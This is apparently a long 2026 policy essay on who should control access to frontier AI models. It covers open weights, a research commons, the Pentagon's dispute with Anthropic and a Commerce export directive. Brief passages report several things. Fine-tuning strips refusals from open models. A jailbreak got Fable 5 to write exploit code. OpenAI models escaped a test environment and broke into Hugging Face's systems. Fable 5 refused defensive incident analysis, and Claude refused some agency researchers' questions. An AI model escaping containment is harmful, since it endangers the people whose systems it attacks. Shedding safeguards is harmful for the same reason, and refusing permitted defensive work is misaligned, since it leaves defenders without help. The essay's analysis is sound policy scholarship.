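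*AI Is for All Americans, Not Just the Gatekeepers*, an essay in the right-wing newsletter The Dossier, also describes a "small, credentialed priesthood" that wants to limit AI to hand-picked trusted parties. It blames the liberal elite that meets at Davos and effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and often worries about human extinction. The essay retells Ayn Rand's novella *Anthem*, in which a street sweeper rediscovers electric light and the ruling scholars reject it because he worked without authorisation and the light threatens the Department of Candles.

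A second essay in The Dossier accuses Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using fear of AI to promote a share offering that would reportedly value the company at $2 trillion. It predicts regulatory capture, in which established companies help write rules that keep competitors out. Even sensible safety rules could have this effect if they were strict, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers than a new one can. Yet the essay accepts that most of the people it attacks believe in the dangers they describe.

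On the left, Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) blames private ownership. It compares two open letters from July 2026. One, from a group including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider use of open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The other, organised by employees of frontier AI companies, called on the US government to support an international effort to slow development and drew more than 1,300 signatures.

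Truthout argues that both letters would leave the same companies in charge. Open weights would help spread corporate products through the economy while Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the markets for the chips and cloud computing needed to run them. A managed slowdown could make the few frontier companies indispensable to the governments regulating them. Neither letter would give workers or the public a say in how companies use AI, or a right to refuse it.

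The two outlets therefore want very different remedies. If a particular ideology is the problem, it should be enough to take power away from its followers and let other companies compete, but if private ownership is the problem, new owners with different beliefs will behave in much the same way. Events in 2026 only partly support the ideological explanation. OpenAI restricted its own cybersecurity model within days of Anthropic, even though the two companies disagree on many things, and in June the US government demanded tighter restrictions than either company had chosen. Truthout's explanation doesn't easily account for the government's role either, because the officials involved did not own the models.

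### Testing the argument

These critics rarely set out their reasoning in full, but most of them rely on something like this:

1. Frontier models are becoming necessary for science, security and ordinary work.
2. Only a few organisations can supply them.
3. Outsiders can neither inspect these suppliers nor replace them.
4. The suppliers' decisions about access answer to nobody.
5. Everyone else therefore depends on the suppliers' goodwill.

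The claim that frontier models are becoming necessary is most convincing for security. A defender's needs depend on what attackers have, so a tool that was good enough last year may be inadequate once attackers get a better one. For most other work, people can easily confuse needing AI with needing the particular models that companies withhold. An accountant, for example, may come to depend on AI without needing Mythos 5.2.

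Few organisations can build a frontier model, because training is expensive and the supply of chips is concentrated. But they do not keep a capability to themselves for long, as the replications of GPT-2 showed, and Anthropic expected rivals to match its Mythos Preview within a year. The same few companies could still have the newest capabilities every year, even if everyone else eventually got each one.

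Outsiders can inspect the suppliers to some extent. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and outside security firms checked many of the flaws it reported. But a developer that keeps its weights private can decide how much outsiders see. Even a model that anyone can download usually can't be fully inspected, because, as Truthout points out, most open-weight developers publish neither their complete training code nor their training data. Customers can also switch suppliers, which the students at MIT could not do, but switching doesn't help anyone whom all the suppliers refuse.

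Gatekeepers do sometimes answer to outsiders. The US government forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts, and criticism from researchers made the company drop the policy that Konwinski described. None of this helped rejected applicants. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can correct or punish it, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced an independent body that reviews individual refusals. Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic, but the same company decides again.

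After these corrections, the group the conclusion applies to narrows from "everyone else" to security researchers, biologists and others who need a restricted capability, have no good substitute for it and cannot appeal. These people already depend on the goodwill of a few companies. For most other people, the argument is a forecast that will come true only if withheld models become much more useful than public ones.

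Many critics add that the gatekeepers will eventually serve themselves. That claim needs evidence about what particular companies have done, because a powerful company might behave well for years even if people depend on it. Two political theorists give reasons to object to the arrangement even before anyone has abused it.

### Dahl's case against expert guardians

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the American political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Americans had in practice left decisions about nuclear weapons, among the most important any government could make, to a small group of officials and specialists. He called rule by such a group guardianship, after the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*. Plato's argument, which still has some appeal, is that governing takes knowledge and good character, most people don't have enough of either, and so those who do should rule.

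Dahl took this seriously as a rival to democracy. To deserve their power, he thought, guardians would need to know what is good for the people they rule, know how to achieve it, and reliably want to do so. He doubted that any group met all these conditions. A physicist can calculate what a bomb would do to a city, but can't use physics to decide whether it is right to threaten that city to deter an invasion. Technical knowledge is also divided among specialists. Someone who understands warheads may know little about Soviet politics, and nobody is an expert in all the gambles that a nuclear strategy involves. Even guardians who began with good motives might come to put their own interests first, and by then the public would have given up its means of removing them.

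Dahl's argument applies to the claim that developers should decide who gets a model because they know it best. Anthropic probably did know better than anyone how well Mythos Preview could find flaws. But it also had to decide how much extra danger to accept so that a small security firm could have the same tools as Cisco. That is a choice between the interests of different people, and no test of the model can settle it. On Dahl's view, the company's knowledge makes it a good adviser but does not give it the right to decide for everyone.

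He thought citizens could delegate decisions to experts, provided that the citizens kept the power to set the aims, judge the results and take the decisions back. He feared that with nuclear weapons the public had gone beyond delegation and lost control altogether.

A defender of the companies could say that Dahl was writing about governments, whose weapons citizens own and pay for, while a company's decision about its own product is usually its own business. This is a reasonable argument for most products, but it is less persuasive when the company justifies its decision by public safety, because it is then making a judgement on behalf of people who are not its customers. A more practical difficulty is that a legislature can't debate every new model before attackers catch up, although it could set rules in advance for how a developer should choose its first users.

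### Pettit's kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people who live under someone else's power are unfree, even if nobody interferes with them. He gives the example of a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but he could do so at any time, so the slave has to stay on his good side. Pettit thinks this slave is plainly unfree, though he might count as free on the familiar view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them.

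Pettit therefore defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could otherwise make. Power to interfere is arbitrary when no rule or outside body effectively checks it, even if its holder uses it kindly. Interference does not always involve domination. A tax law restricts what people can do with their money, but it does not subject them to domination if they share control over the law on fair terms.

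On this account, Kotok's position at MIT was still objectionable after the operators let him press the buttons, because he had to keep pleasing them. A researcher with access to a restricted model might likewise hesitate to criticise the company that granted it, even if the company never threatened them. Whether researchers actually hold back is an empirical question, but Pettit would object to the arrangement even if they all spoke freely.

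Under Pettit's theory, Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos Preview in April would matter less than whether anyone could have made the company justify or change the decision.

Pettit's theory doesn't imply that everyone should have every model, because private individuals can dominate people too. If criminals can use a powerful hacking model and a hospital has no defence, the hospital is at their mercy. A gatekeeper that stops the criminals could reduce domination overall, provided that some outside body can check the gatekeeper. In this theory, a company also has more power over people if it controls something important to them that they can't get elsewhere, so controlling access to the only adequate defence against an attack is much more serious than controlling access to a slightly better chatbot.

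### What defenders of the gatekeepers reply

Society already trusts many gatekeepers. Doctors decide who gets dangerous drugs, airlines decide who flies their planes, and central bankers set interest rates without a public vote. Most people accept these arrangements because they would be worse off without them. Weinberg similarly wrote that the superintendent of a nuclear plant had at least as much responsibility as the pilot of a 747, and that the public should recognise this.

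People also accept expert gatekeepers because somebody else checks them. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, and a patient can sue or ask for a second opinion. Independent investigators examine plane crashes and publish what they find. In the United States, Congress defines the central bank's goals, the Senate votes on its governors, and its chair has to testify regularly. An applicant whom Anthropic or OpenAI refuses has nothing comparable. These examples show that a free society can have gatekeepers, but they support placing AI companies under similar rules more than they support leaving the companies as they are.

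Defenders can also point out that the public already has very good models. The MIT students could not run the IBM 704 themselves, while anyone who pays can use Fable 5.2. On most tasks the restricted version, Mythos, is barely better, so "priesthood" is an exaggeration for most users in 2026. But customers with hosted access have no guarantee that it will continue, as Anthropic's customers found in June. The comparison between Fable and Mythos also leaves out any stronger models that the companies have not released.

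Another reply is that refusing to sell something is not the same as ruling people. A baker who turns away a customer has not taken control of that customer's life, and Anthropic can't tax or imprison anyone. This is generally right, but it depends on what the seller controls. Pettit counts it as a form of interference when a pharmacist refuses, without good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine. Lawmakers have sometimes taken a similar view of important services. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required American railroads to charge reasonable rates and forbade them to favour some customers unduly over others. A farmer with only one railroad nearby could do little if it refused to carry his grain on fair terms.

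If AI models become as important as railroads were, the same reasoning would support some duty to serve customers fairly. That duty would not require a developer to sell every capability to everyone, any more than a pharmacist has to sell opioids without a prescription. For now, a security tester with no adequate substitute for a restricted model is much more like the farmer than an ordinary Fable customer is.

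Finally, several critics would profit from wider access. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power. All four signed the open-weights letter, though Google keeps the weights of its strongest models private. Konwinski's company Databricks sells tools for building with AI models, including open ones, and Howard's teaching is more useful if people have models they can modify. The Dossier and Truthout don't sell AI, but both depend on readers who share their politics.

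These interests are a good reason to check the critics' factual claims, especially Nvidia's claim that open models make the country safer. But critics with such interests can still be right, and it is true that a refused applicant has no independent appeal. The companies they criticise also earn money from the restrictions, since customers who can't download a model have to pay to use it.

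## The case for open weights and a public research commons

People who want to end dependence on gatekeepers have made two main proposals. One is that developers publish the weights of capable models, which would give everyone a finished model to run and change. The other is a research commons, a body with public or charitable funding and enough computing power to build leading models. A country could have either without the other, since a company can publish weights without a public body, and a public body could decide to keep a dangerous model private.

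### What downloadable weights give their users

People who have downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer decides later. An order like the US directive of June 2026 could make it illegal to use a downloaded model, but it could not switch the copies off.

Open-weight models can also help defenders when another model's safeguards block their work. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download, found this in July after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. The company first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, but the model's safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defence from attack. According to a CNBC report, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese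 developer Z.ai, and quickly contained the attack. Hugging Face has a business interest in open models, and one incident doesn't show how often such refusals do harm. Vetted access might also have solved the problem, but only if the company had obtained it beforehand, because a firm under attack can't wait days for approval.

Open weights also limit what a gatekeeper can charge. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 points at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. A cheaper alternative gives even customers who prefer Claude some bargaining power. It does less for people a gatekeeper has refused, unless the open model has the capability they need.

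### The Open Weights letter

In July 2026, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. One of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had just beaten leading American models on some tests. An open letter published on 24 July tried to prevent such restrictions. Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asks policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also asks them not to treat all distillation as theft, and to address unlawful copying through narrower laws and contracts. It argues that open weights let organisations choose a cheaper model for routine work, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier.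 On security, it argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Signing the letter did not commit a company to anything, including publishing a model. This may help explain why OpenAI and Google, which were not among the first 25 signatories, could join within ten days while keeping the weights of their strongest models private. Both appear on the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic does not. When the letter came out, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the leaders in closed models would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. Anthropic's absence may therefore reflect its commercial interest as well as its views on safety.

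Many signatories besides the chip and cloud companies would profit from open models. Dell sells servers to run them. Box and ServiceNow sell business software and would pay less to add AI to it. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that would also save money. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that Nvidia has committed $26 billion over five years to open-weight models. He thinks such models protect Nvidia from its cloud customers by preventing them from controlling access to every leading model.

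Some supporters of openness think the letter's requests are too modest. The computer scientist Ben Recht welcomes it in argmin's *Public Intelligence* but urges the signatories to support models with public training code and data as well, since nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone. For a similar reason, Stasenko (2026) says in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* that no AI is open source in the way software can be. A programmer with an operating system's source code can change any line and rebuild the whole system.

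### Why open weights are hard to make safe

The main objection to open weights is that users can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to refuse them. Anyone with the weights can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Any filters the developer runs outside the model don't protect against this, because they run on the developer's servers.

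Researchers repeatedly removed refusals from open models in this way in 2025 and 2026, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) raised this concern about GLM-5.2 after two security evaluations found that it matched leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Asawa and Gonzalez, computer scientists who favour more openness, write in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that there is currently no way to enforce safeguards on a model after a broad release of its weights. The Open Weights letter itself says that the developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

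Users can also make a model more capable after its release. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could already download. Z.ai says in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. A criminal gang probably couldn't repeat that training, but a government might. Tests on the day of release may therefore underestimate what people will eventually do with the weights.

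### Marginal risk

Supporters of open weights reply that a release should count as dangerous only if it lets people do harm they could not already do. This marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it, and it can be negative if the model helps defenders more than attackers.

GLM-5.3 shows that the answer can differ from one capability to another. Z.ai published these scores on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, and ExploitBench, which measures progress towards working attacks on well-defended software:

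| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but it refused almost all advanced security requests from ordinary users. For criminals, the more relevant comparison was therefore between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they could download and modify. GLM-5.3 was only slightly better than Kimi K3 at finding flaws, but much better at exploiting them.

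In July, US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, where the most serious result is for a model to run code of its choosing on a target. Kimi K3 failed to do this on all 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. This is good evidence that releasing Kimi K3 added little to the risk of the worst attacks. But it also means that attackers relying on open models had little of this ability before August, so GLM-5.3 may have increased it.

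OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a closed competitor, but Z.ai's own scores give his warning some support.

A weakness of the marginal-risk argument is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each add 5 percentage points to attackers' success rate, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, although together they have added 50. But a single American company can't prevent this by holding back if Z.ai will publish a similar model anyway. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible test for one company's decision, but a poor one for a government or an international agreement that could influence many developers at once.

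### Why open weights do not spread power by themselves

Few people can run the largest open models on their own machines. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 753 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A user would need at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus room for the model's working data. Compressing each weight to half a byte would reduce the minimum to five chips, usually with some loss of quality.

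Most users therefore rent computing power. If one host turns them away, they can try another, which they can't do when only the developer has the weights. But the hosts depend on the concentrated chip and cloud markets that Truthout describes.

Developers can also attach conditions to a release. In mid-August, Z.ai said it would delay the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai was briefly a gatekeeper much like Anthropic, though its partners got a much shorter head start. If defenders patch half of the remaining flaws every four months, about 92% would still be open after two weeks.

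The licence also became stricter. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model. noze's *GLM-5.3* says that the new weights, released on 25 August (28 August according to Tunguz), have an extra condition in their licence. A company whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before it sells access to the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it.

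This condition does little for security. Criminals can ignore the licence, and a host with $9 billion in revenue needs no review. The condition mostly affects the largest cloud companies, which could otherwise compete with Z.ai's own hosted service. For nearly everyone else, the licence works much like the old one, and Z.ai published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the standard MIT terms. Still, within about two months, Z.ai went from letting anyone host its flagship to requiring some firms to ask permission.

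A developer can also stop publishing weights. Its old models would still work, but they would soon fall behind. Companies make four of the five families of capable open models that Stasenko lists, and the fifth, OLMo, comes from a research institute. The supply of open models therefore depends largely on whether companies keep finding it worthwhile to publish them. A research commons could reduce that dependence.

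### Konwinski's research commons

Konwinski, who criticised Anthropic for assuming that it could decide who does frontier research, wants to build what he calls a "heavyweight contender in the open". Funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, it would give researchers from many institutions frontier-scale computing, access to the best models and operational support. Researchers could then do leading work without joining a private laboratory. Heath (2026), in *The fight to keep AI research in the open*, reports that the leading companies pay researchers over ten times as much as universities do, up from two or three times a decade ago.

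Konwinski had already put $100 million of his own money into the Laude Institute, a nonprofit for computer science research that he launched in June 2025. By June 2026, it had given small, fast grants to 15 teams. It also runs a competition called Moonshots, in which eight teams won $250,000 each to develop plans for larger laboratories.

On 30 June 2026, the institute brought AI researchers, academics and executives to San Francisco for a one-day meeting called Open Frontier. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) reports that Konwinski told them the frontier would close only through decisions made by people like them. Konwinski wrote the next day that the meeting had resolved to create the commons, but gave no budget or timetable.

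Asawa and Gonzalez make a fuller argument for such institutions. They think people are wrongly choosing between two bad outcomes, in which either a few companies control powerful AI or anyone can download dangerous models. In their view, regulation will fail if nearly everyone who understands frontier models works for the companies that governments want to regulate. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose designs remained secret while independent scientists knew enough physics to warn the public and challenge government policy.

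One proposal would create permanent nonprofit institutions to do frontier research, train researchers and policymakers, and share knowledge without always publishing weights. Trusted outsiders could study the internals of a company's model under secure conditions, and the company would no longer have sole control over who they were or what they examined. Unlike open weights, this would let outsiders study models that are too dangerous to release.

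Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that some frontier companies began with similar aims and then adopted for-profit structures to pay for their research. They think permanent backing from governments, industry and philanthropists would prevent a repeat. But this backing is hard to guarantee, because legislators can cut budgets and donors can change their minds. Their essay is also not independent support for Konwinski's plan, since they thank him for comments and Gonzalez helps lead a new AI laboratory at Berkeley that the Laude Institute funds.

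### What a commons could afford

The public and charitable sums available so far are much smaller than the billions of dollars that, by Konwinski's all-in estimate, a new frontier model costs:

- The Laude Institute has Konwinski's $100 million. It is giving the Berkeley laboratory $3 million a year for five years, according to Observer's *Perplexity AI and Databricks Co-Founder Andy Konwinski Launches $100M A.I. Institute* (2025). Laude Institute's *Moonshots* describes plans for one to four further centres, each costing $10 million or more over three to five years.
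- The US National Science Foundation, or NSF, has announced a $100 million programme to give researchers more computing power, data and other AI resources.
- A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife had donated $108.3 million in computing by May, as Observer's *The Tech Billionaires Funding A.I.’s Next Chapter on Campus* (2026) reports.
- National Compute, a company that pools computing power from several suppliers, planned to donate $100 million in credits for US government science, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*.
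- Two British university laboratories will share £60 million over six years, according to ITPro's *AMD pledges support for Oxford frontier AI research lab*.

These sums total roughly half a billion dollars. That would pay for about half of a training run, even if the run cost only $1 billion, and most of the donors intend the money for other uses. A $10 million Moonshots laboratory would have 1% of the cost of that run to spend over several years.

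Recht is more optimistic. He says DeepSeek and Moonshot AI arguably trained models for under $10 million, though he acknowledges that nobody has precise estimates. That figure presumably covers only the final successful training run, while Konwinski's figures include much more. Catching up to leading models also costs less than developing them first. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry even suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment.

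A commons could lawfully avoid paying for every stage of training by starting from an open model, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, but it would then depend on companies to keep publishing good models. Konwinski doesn't expect to match the companies' budgets. He hopes that scarcity will lead researchers to new designs and safety methods, and that an open community can create the tests that developers try to do well on. One of Laude's first grants produced such a test, Terminal-Bench, which Anthropic cited when it released Claude 4. Creating such tests is a realistic goal for $100 million, but it would not give a model as capable as Mythos to a security researcher who had been refused access.

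### Who would control the commons

A commons with limited computing power would have to turn some applicants away, and its staff or advisers would decide which ones. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that Moonshots is already an example of how this can go wrong. The programme is receiving $17.25 million from the National Science Foundation, and its selection committee includes senior people from Google and Microsoft. Bak-Coleman identified thirteen academics on the committee who were likely to have applied for grants, and found that eight were on teams funded in the first round, including one who was on two of them.

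Even if these members did not judge their own proposals, their colleagues on the committee did. Bak-Coleman also objects to the topics chosen, such as retraining workers, which he thinks suit the AI industry. He says companies can influence science without corrupting anyone if they support honest researchers whose questions happen to be convenient. The same could happen in a commons that relied on companies for its chips and models.

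The applicants Moonshots rejected could still look for money elsewhere, but if a commons held the only frontier-scale computing outside the companies, researchers it turned down might have no other way to get access.

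## The case for government control of access, and its record in 2026

A research commons would still have to choose among applicants, as Anthropic and OpenAI do now. Supporters of government control think elected officials should make such choices when they affect national security, because voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, made a similar point in February 2026 when he told the company's executives that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

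Officials may also know about threats that companies cannot detect by testing their own models and watching their own customers. An intelligence agency, for example, may have learned that a foreign state is preparing to attack power grids. Governments also already control comparable technologies. American companies need a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor and permission to sell weapons abroad. The Commerce Department restricts sales of chips to China and, according to Just Security, has fairly regularly done so through private letters to individual companies.

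Some comparisons don't favour control. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s but had relaxed most of those limits by 2000, partly because people abroad could get similar software elsewhere. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to control, like a reactor, while an open-weight model is more like encryption software.

Anthropic accepts much of this case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. In June the company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair legal process. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how officials should decide. An election gives officials authority to act within the law, but it does not let anyone check a particular decision. Dahl's example of unaccountable guardians was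 a group of officials and specialists in a democracy.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the first big confrontation of 2026, the company, Anthropic, was the one refusing. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

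In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

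On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk. That would label it a danger to national security and shut it out of work with the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might treat it as indispensable to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

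Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that decisions about how the military fights belonged to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He issued the formal determination under two statutes on 3 March. Six days later, Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one challenging the designation under each statute.

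The lost contract mattered little to Anthropic's finances. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, point out that the company's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February and over $47 billion in May. Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors was a bigger threat, and some contractors did stop using Claude. But many members of the public started using it, and on 28 February Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. The Pentagon had alternatives, and by 1 May it had arranged to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

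### Two courts, two results

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had punished it without a fair hearing. It also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the first of the two statutes.

The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after the Pentagon had installed them. Government lawyers later backed away from this claim, which left only the argument that officials could not trust the company. Yet the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after calling it a danger. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District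 of California agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but did not agree that it could organise a boycott of Anthropic.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe, in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might cause deaths by refusing to cooperate during an operation. They pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms.

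The evidence about refusals is thin. It appears to concern the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the one built for national security work. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and the California court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The objection about terms is stronger. A commander might reasonably avoid a supplier that reserves the right to object to a mission, even if the supplier is honest and its objection is sound.

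The rulings conflict only in part. The D.C. majority accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that the second statute does not require one, whereas the dissenting judge thought it does. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it, but it cannot forbid those contractors to use Claude for anything else. The courts did reach opposite conclusions on the Constitution. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process arguments.

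On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that the Pentagon decided first and found its reasons later. They also warned that no company could promise to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. The best-known signatories, including Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, advised Democratic presidents, though others served Republicans. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit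 Rehearing Bid*.

### The executive order of 2 June

While these cases were under way, the White House was deciding how to handle models like Mythos Preview. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that it postponed a 21 May signing ceremony for the executive order because of worries about American competitiveness, then cut the proposed government review from 90 days to 30. Trump signed the order privately on 2 June.

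The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
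3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. A trusted partner is an organisation approved for early or fuller access.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company that officials leave off the list of partners cannot use the order to challenge its exclusion.

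There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and attackers might use detailed test results to choose which models to try to steal. Those reasons don't apply to the choice of partners. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order contains no criteria for choosing who gets it.

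JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the White House presented the order as work done "hand-in-hand with American industry," in contrast to what it called the top-down approach of the Biden years. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the AI caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful systems under the order, which was the opposite of most later critics' complaint.

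### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring all foreign nationals from both models. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

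The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same flaws. Every model tested could also write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable models.

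Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the other models were public, so outsiders could repeat the comparison. If the result is correct, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do, and the directive deprived American defenders of two useful models. Officials may have had other information they did not share. But the evidence known to have prompted the directive came from a private company, so this case does little to support the claim that the government decides better because of its secret intelligence.

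The government relaxed the directive in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). These partners were US organisations. Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, when Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

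Anthropic's concessions included a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, as well as staff and computing power for testing them. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That wording is hard to reconcile with an order signed four weeks earlier that denied creating any system of clearance.

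### Was using Fable an export?

The government did not publish the directive, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The Commerce Department had used such letters for chips, but Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of an AI model.

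The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was doubtful. The main rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence work by users from specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. His letter covered foreign nationals from every country, so a Canadian student in Boston would have needed a licence. He also did not say in the letter what military intelligence work the models made possible.

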